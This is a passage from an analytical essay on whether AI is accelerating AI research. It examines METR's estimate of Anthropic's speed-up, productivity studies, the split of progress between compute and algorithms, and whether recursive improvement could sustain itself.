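| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

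The main estimate is that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its old pace in one year. The confidence interval covers only the scatter in the scores and assumes that METR's method is right. The wider range comes from varying the method, and its lower end of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading and leave 1.9 roughly right.

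METR thought AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

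AI's contribution to the acceleration is the increase in pace multiplied by AI's share of that increase. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72). Other plausible inputs give a wide range of results.

| Total acceleration | AI's own effect if it caused 50% | AI's own effect if it caused 80% |
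|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |

News coverage simplified METR's estimate considerably. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate covers only scores on well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how those scores relate to more general ability. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, mentions most of these limits and still considers the main finding significant, which seems fair.

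Readers have to trust METR for much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR was biased towards finding an acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial one.

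### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

With Anthropic's unreleased models included, it is hard to defend the view that its record shows a single jump when Mythos Preview came out, with the same pace before and after. The public models alone could be read that way. Mowshowitz notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

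A one-off jump at Mythos might still explain some of the 1.9, but probably not all of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and start dates. After allowing for the jump, the commenter found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new line started ten weeks later to give researchers time to learn to use the model. These are quick fits to a handful of points. The commenter's best guess was that Anthropic's pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2 times.

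The most interesting rival explanation is that Anthropic went through a similar speed-up to OpenAI's, but later. A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running series, points out that the slope of the industry's best ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. It is therefore odd to credit them with a very similar acceleration at Anthropic a year later. Because each company sped up only once, the industry is not moving four times as fast as it was in 2023.

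This explanation fits the timing well and agrees with METR's view that other factors were at work in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's claim that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration. Both could be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI then kept it going, since the gains from a new method usually shrink once researchers have found the easy ones. But METR's reasons for its claim are redacted. Anthropic's scores over the next year should help distinguish the two explanations. They should settle onto a straight line if Anthropic has simply caught up with a method, but the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve if AI is the main cause.

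Hiring is another possible cause. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest, according to dprkay. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Experimental compute may matter more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

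*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45*

If a company doubles both inputs, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If other factors accounted for 20% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI's share would be 55% of the remaining 80%, or 44%.

Davidson (2026) takes the opposite view in *Updates from METR report*, writing that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. Outsiders don't have the figures to settle the disagreement. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

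The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI also caused the purchase. Someone forecasting Anthropic's overall pace can reasonably count the effect of those chips as part of AI's contribution, but not when asking whether the acceleration could sustain itself, because that question assumes a fixed amount of computing power.

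### A measure without benchmarks

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that does not use benchmarks. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. If pretraining loss started to improve faster, the change would therefore be hard to explain by reasoning models or tuning to benchmarks.

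OpenAI reported the loss for each of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had saved up, and then used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but treats it as the default unless another explanation proves better.

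Spreading the gains over the delay gives a rough estimate of how much the delay could explain. If the faster fall totaled 0.117 over nine months, and the previous two years contributed 0.044, the combined fall is 0.161 over two and three-quarter years. That averages 0.059 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate. The delay could therefore account for most of the sevenfold figure and still leave a real acceleration. AI may not have caused even that acceleration, since OpenAI was also training larger models.

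Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. With curves from two companies, forecasters can check whether a bend has an industry-wide cause or comes from the history of one company's training runs.

### Do people work faster with AI?

If AI is speeding up AI research, researchers should be getting more done. In the best-known experiment on this question, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

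That result comes from people using the tools of early 2025 on large codebases they already knew, so it provides almost no evidence about how useful the models of late 2026 are. It still shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them any time.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back the tasks they expected it to help with most, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, writes that developers' preference for AI had by then become too strong for a randomised trial to be possible.

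Researchers have since had to rely more on people's own estimates. In METR's 2026 survey, engineers and researchers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. An earlier Anthropic document, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 among heavy users. The company's March 2026 poll found a median of about 4 times, and by November staff were informally reporting about 12 times, according to Cotra.

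These surveys asked different people different questions, so the rise from 2 to 12 is not a clean trend. The trial gives one rough way to discount the survey estimates. Developers in the trial thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor in March, their true gain was about 2.7 times. But there is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower estimate for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April.

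Counts of code don't depend on anyone's memory. Favaro and Clark reported in their June essay that Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was more than 80%, but that share is weak evidence about productivity. They also reported an eightfold rise in the code merged by the typical engineer, which is better evidence only if a line of code is as useful as it used to be.

### From faster coding to faster research

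An eightfold gain in coding turns into a much smaller gain in AI progress, and each step of the calculation takes some of it away. The first step is Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

*1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)*

With *p* at 40% and *s* at 8, as in the earlier example, this is about 1.5.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's figures show that they haven't. If every project needed the same amount of code as before, a researcher who finished projects 1.5 times as fast would write 1.5 times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they would write at most 1.7 times as much. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must be using code for things they would once have done another way or not at all.

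Kwa therefore uses a different model, in which researchers can do more of whatever work has become faster. In its simplest form, their total output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time. If coding took half their time, an eightfold increase in code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. With a 40% share, the figure is 2.3. The estimate depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, it must have become far faster to write before people would produce eight times as much, and the time saved goes to other work. If it is a good substitute, a modest gain in speed would lead people to write far more of it. Across a wide range of assumptions, Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.9.

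The quality of the code affects the estimate more. AI may speed up routine code much more than code where a mistake would be serious, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In the 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central figure of 1.83. Dividing by that figure lowers the estimate to about 2.

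Some of the new code also has little value. The economist Tom Cunningham uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page to monitor long-running AI agents and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If AI does such a task in one hour instead of 20, the researcher has not gained 19 hours of useful work, because nobody would have spent 20 hours on it. Overall, Kwa estimates a speedup of about 2.5 times as of July 2026, and notes that others at METR disagree.

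More productive researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments, so software progress speeds up by less than their productivity does. With experimental compute held fixed, Greenblatt's model raises the gain in labour to the power 0.55, so a researcher gain of 2.5 times makes software progress about 1.65 times as fast. Applying the same steps to Anthropic's earlier code counts shows that AI's contribution became large only recently.

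| Quarter | Code merged per person, compared with before AI | Researcher output | Software progress | Software progress if AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, as the table assumes, then software progress in late 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise more steeply, was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That speedup is too small to double the company's pace, which suggests that something else started the acceleration.

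Finally, capabilities also grow because companies train models with more computing power, and AI does not speed that part up. Greenblatt has estimated that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. If software progress is 1.65 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the eightfold gain in code translates to overall progress that is about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

Cotra works through the same steps backwards, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress and growth in training compute stays the same, software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double, though she allows for a range of 2 to 3. She also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.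 Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, keeping up the new pace for several months takes even more labour. She estimates a labour gain of perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her estimate assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling, and the staff figures are informal reports of the kind that the 2025 trial gave reason to distrust. A tenfold gain is also hard to get from coding alone. If coding took half of researchers' time, they would have to produce a hundred times as much code as before, and the last published figure was eight times. AI would need to help a great deal with choosing experiments and interpreting results, where it has been weakest. This is possible, since Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October.

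The code counts fit more easily with a smaller role for AI. If AI was making progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast by the middle of 2026, and total progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI accounted for roughly half of the acceleration. That is closer to Tadepalli's figure than to METR's 80%. But METR saw three more months of data and much that Anthropic would not let it publish, so its higher estimate deserves considerable weight. For late 2026, 1.3 to 1.8 times seems a reasonable range for AI's own effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic. The effect is probably smaller at other companies, since the acceleration across all developers is smaller.

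## How much of the progress is bought with computing power?

A company can make a better model without any new ideas by training it with more computing power. If most AI progress came from bigger training runs, self-improving software would add little, and a start-up would have little chance against laboratories that can spend a hundred times as much. According to one of the most thorough published estimates, bigger training runs and better methods have contributed about equally to progress, though the margin of error is very wide. In December 2026 Anthropic attributed most of the progress to better methods.

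### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much of a country's growth comes from additional workers and machines, and they credit whatever is left over to better technology. The equivalent for AI is:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Effective compute is the computing power needed to train an equally capable model with an earlier year's methods. If it rises 24-fold in a year while training compute rises fourfold, better methods must account for the remaining factor of six. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of progress depend on their logarithms. The share from better methods is log 6 ÷ log 24, or 56%.

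This calculation never measures the methods themselves, so a mistake about training compute becomes an equal and opposite mistake about methods. If effective compute rises 24-fold, the possibilities include:

| True growth in training compute | Growth from better methods | Methods' share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 times | 78% |
| 4 times | 6 times | 56% |
| 8 times | 3 times | 35% |

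Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the estimated growth rate. But if outsiders overestimate only the newest model's compute by a factor of three, they will underestimate that year's improvement in methods by the same factor.

Effective compute is also hard to estimate, because tests give scores rather than numbers of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to convert between scores and compute. It draws on three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods for every size of model within a family, so the larger models' higher scores had to come from compute. On average, doubling the training compute added about 0.12 points on the paper's scale.

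The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, and growth in compute could not explain about 0.30 points of that. Gaining 0.30 points from compute alone would take about two and a half doublings, or about six times as much compute. Better methods therefore had the same effect each year as a sixfold increase in compute, and they accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement.

### How fast compute has grown

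Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown at the same rate since August 2024, according to its *AI scaling*.

Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to a 2024 estimate. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI.

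The leading laboratories have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the laboratories' growth could slow once they use much more of the total, because it would then depend on how fast factories can make chips.

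### Why estimates of better methods differ

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2.5-fold to 9-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, which is about 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Skill at predicting text | 2.5 times |
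| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | Training needed to match GPT-2 | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | Up to 2025 | Benchmark scores | 9 times (range 3 to 40) |

The two lower estimates concern how well a model predicts text, so they leave out reinforcement learning, which can matter a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December article, gives figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025. All three had the same pretraining loss, a measure of text prediction, at 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

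Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so its gains don't fit neatly under either more compute or better methods. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training models to reason probably improves them more per additional unit of compute than pretraining does. If so, a company that moves compute from pretraining to reasoning will seem to have found a better method. The move may bring a large gain, but the company can't keep repeating it.

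Much of the range in the higher estimates comes from the conversion between scores and compute. Methods improved fourfold a year if the conversion is based on the Llama 2 models, and twentyfold if it is based on the Llama 3.1 models. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because their training compute does not include the compute the larger model used.

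The most important disagreement is about whether better methods help models of every size equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested this in its historical data and found that size made a negligible difference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together saved only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped.

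They then compared models of different sizes. The *transformer*, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of skill, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could explain to the transformer and a better rule, adopted in 2022, for dividing compute between model size and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the new rule as the correction of a mistake, so nobody should expect it to happen again.

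If Gundlach and colleagues are right, companies would have gained much less from better methods without the growth in compute, and small developers would benefit less than large ones from the same discovery. But the experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million adjustable values, and the conclusions about larger models are extrapolations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the study left out many newer techniques, including several in the published designs of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The period studied also ends before reasoning models appeared.

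### Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many had used considerably fewer. He said that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high.

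A figure below 10²⁶ is surprisingly low. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from there, the leading models would have reached almost 3 × 10²⁷ by the autumn of 2026. A Claude model just under 10²⁶ used only about five times as much as GPT-4, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. If effective compute had still risen 24-fold a year, better methods would have had to contribute a factor of 15 a year rather than six. This illustration is rough because it compares models from two companies and may leave out the largest Claude models.

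In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt's guess in the spring that Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ operations could still be right.

The disclosure makes the size of a training run a poorer guide to what a model can do. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data.

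There is some reason to trust the figure. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A company would not normally invent a reason to regulate itself more strictly. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, a claim that would please shareholders. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see its competitors' training data, so the comparison is partly a guess.

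Outsiders can't check the figure for any particular model. McCandlish has said it includes reinforcement learning, but it isn't clear whether it includes compute that other models used to produce training data. Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses data that a larger model produced with another 2 × 10²⁶. Leaving out the compute used to produce the data would understate the total by a factor of five, and growth accounting would attribute the difference to better methods.

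### What laboratories do with their compute

The training runs that produce released models use a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimated that these runs took a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments and models that OpenAI never released. Laboratories also need compute to serve customers and run AI agents for their own staff.

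Developing better methods therefore takes compute too. In Greenblatt's model, experimental compute accounts for 45% of the improvement in methods if it grows as fast as research labour. If better methods account for 56% of progress, as in the first example, experimental compute contributes about 25 percentage points of that. Adding the 44% from larger training runs brings the total for compute to 69%. The true share could be higher, because laboratories have probably increased their compute faster than their staff. Anthropic can therefore be right that algorithms dominate, even if compute, including compute used for experiments, is responsible for most of the progress.

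Laboratories have begun to publish a little about how they divide their compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies report how they allocate it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to AI-led research and about 6% to safety. One week may not be typical, since a single large training run could change both percentages.

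OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold. The share can't exceed 100% now, so it must have started below 1%. A hundredfold rise could have taken it from 0.005% to 0.5% or from 0.5% to 50%, and only the second would transform how the company does research. The growth is good evidence that OpenAI uses coding agents much more, but not that its research is faster.

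Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Outsiders can estimate a company's total from the chips it owns and rents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does this for five leading developers. How a company divides that compute among uses is harder to verify. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, publish the totals every two weeks and let an auditor check them. They think additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. But they admit that it is hard to define which research improves capabilities, since safety work can do so too.

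### What $650 million buys

Suppose a start-up raises $650 million, as Recursive did, and spends 70% of it on compute. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, the $455 million buys 182 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. The total is then:

*182 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations*

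The prices in this table are assumptions, and $2.50 may be too low for late 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that compute prices might be rising in the spring, and Epoch AI reported in May that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than supply. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Nvidia's B200, for example, is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision.

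| Chip and price per hour | Chip-hours | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.50 | 182 million | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 at $4 | 114 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| B200 at $5 | 91 million | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| B200 at $5, with less precise arithmetic at twice the speed | 91 million | 5.9 × 10²⁶ |

All four totals are above 10²⁶, so the start-up could afford a training run as large as those used for most 2026 Claude models. At the original price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $176 million. Before December, an investor might reasonably have assumed that a start-up with $650 million could not pay for a frontier model.

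However, the start-up could not afford the research that made such a small run sufficient. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to You. At that rate, it would spend the start-up's entire $455 million budget in about four days. Some of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but even if only half went to research, the start-up's budget would cover just over eight days of that research.

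If the start-up keeps a tenth of its compute for a final training run, it has about $410 million left for experiments. Here is how many it could run at the original price:

| Size of each experiment | Cost of each | Number it could afford |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | $18,000 | 23,000 |
| 10²⁴ operations | $1.8 million | 230 |
| 10²⁵ operations | $18 million | 23 |

Some of this money would go to running the AI researchers themselves. If each of 30 employees used $7,000 of AI a day, as the heaviest users at OpenAI do, the bill would be about $50 million a year at public prices.

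Thousands of small experiments are enough to support a claim that AI can find faster code, improve the program around a language model, or set records at training small models. Recursive has already set such records. The start-up could also take a freely available model and improve it through reinforcement learning. But it could run only 23 experiments a tenth the size of a 10²⁶ run, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at full size.

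The budget is also too small for a long series of frontier models that each build the next. Five generations at 10²⁶ operations each would cost about $880 million, not counting experiments. At 10²⁵ they would cost $88 million, so the start-up could demonstrate repeated self-improvement on smaller models. These cost estimates do not show whether faster research would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

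An investor could ask the start-up to test its AI's discoveries in training runs of several sizes. If a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, it has a good chance of helping a much larger model. If the factor falls from three to two and then to 1.3, the saving will probably disappear at the scale of a frontier model.

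## Would faster AI research keep accelerating by itself?

AI's help with research was probably still too weak in mid-2026 to keep progress accelerating without more researchers and chips. The best public estimate comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who worked out a condition for self-sustaining acceleration and checked it against the available data. By their figures, AI research fell short of that condition by less than a factor of two, and some published values for one of the inputs would close the gap.

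### The loop in three links

Better methods let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model does more of the research, which raises what Cunningham and colleagues call research effort, a single measure that combines human researchers, AI agents and experiments. More research effort then produces better methods. But ideas tend to become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against this loop.

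Each link has a strength, or elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1:

*return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to methods > 1*

The return to research is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when research effort rises by 1% and stays at that level. It already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

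Suppose a company hires enough people to improve its methods by 1%. If the three strengths multiply to 1.2, that improvement leads to a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, and progress keeps speeding up. If they multiply to 0.5, it leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. A weak loop can double the benefit of hiring, but progress slows once the hiring stops.

The condition leaves out the revenue and investment that better models bring in. That money can buy more chips, which also speeds up progress, but the question here is whether research would keep accelerating without it.

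### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because methods had improved about threefold a year while research effort, judged by the growth of staff and chips, had also roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to methods at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that 1% better methods add 0.065 points to a model's score and twice as good methods add about 4.5.

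There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. (The percentages are logarithmic, so this is an ordinary increase of about 17%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by that much.

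Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive since then, as they reported in the March 2026 poll, their productivity has grown by about 9% per point. The three strengths then multiply to 0.56.

Even 9% is probably too high, because the staff may have overestimated their gains and still have to wait for experiments. If labour accounts for 55% of research effort, as in Greenblatt's model, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

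The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly methods have been improving. The table assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 790 times |
| 1.7 times | 0.5 | 31% | 140 times |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 12 times |
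| 5.2 times | 1.5 | 10% | 5.2 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |

The sixfold estimate that Ho and colleagues derived from benchmarks would lower the threshold to about 9%, almost the same as the staff poll figure. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, tenfold a year, would lower the threshold below the poll figure. But effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because they left out the growing use of AI agents. If effort grew fivefold a year while methods improved threefold, the threshold would be 23%.

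An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised that to four times. The early gain would be about 3% a point and the recent one about 25%, well above the threshold, but the average would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

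By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times, three times the March figure. That rise would clear the threshold of 15% per point if the company's models had improved by no more than seven points in those eight months, but they probably improved by more. By the paper's figures, making methods three times better and training runs four times larger each year adds about 16 points a year, or 11 in eight months. At that pace, the reported gains would have risen by about 10% per point, or 5% if the models were improving twice as fast.

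Research spending offers another way to estimate the missing link. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share spent on running AI agents indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by the value of a one-point improvement, which a 2023 study suggests is roughly equal to running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. At 30%, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. This is only a rough check, because companies don't publish the share and the 2023 study predates reasoning models. But it also suggests that the loop was still too weak.

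### A shortage of experiments

The links may weaken as AI improves, because research also needs things that AI can't supply. The best-studied example is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using many more chips per researcher, that would suggest chips and researchers can replace each other.

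The answer depended on what was counted. Counting raw computing power gave an *elasticity of substitution* of 2.58, which means that extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. Counting the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models gave a figure of about zero, which means that more researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. For example, a laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year at full size still can't test more than 20 if AI expands its list of ideas from 100 to 1,000.

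Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. The more optimistic result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. That puts it below 1, the dividing line between inputs that can replace each other and inputs that hold each other back.

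AI might get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. For this to keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of full size were always sufficient, a company could run a thousand times as many, but that number wouldn't grow as its AI improved.

### Methods that need scale, and data

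A company with a fixed supply of chips may also stop benefiting from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past advances saved far more compute in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as training runs keep growing, so AI could invent methods that would bring no benefit until someone built a larger data centre.

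This also makes past rates of progress a poor guide to progress with fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. They assume this design needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer, whatever the model's size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with the older LSTM design, but would show no progress after the initial halving when compared with ordinary transformers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of only 1.5-fold a year for small models. That rate is in the first row of the table above and raises the threshold to 42%.

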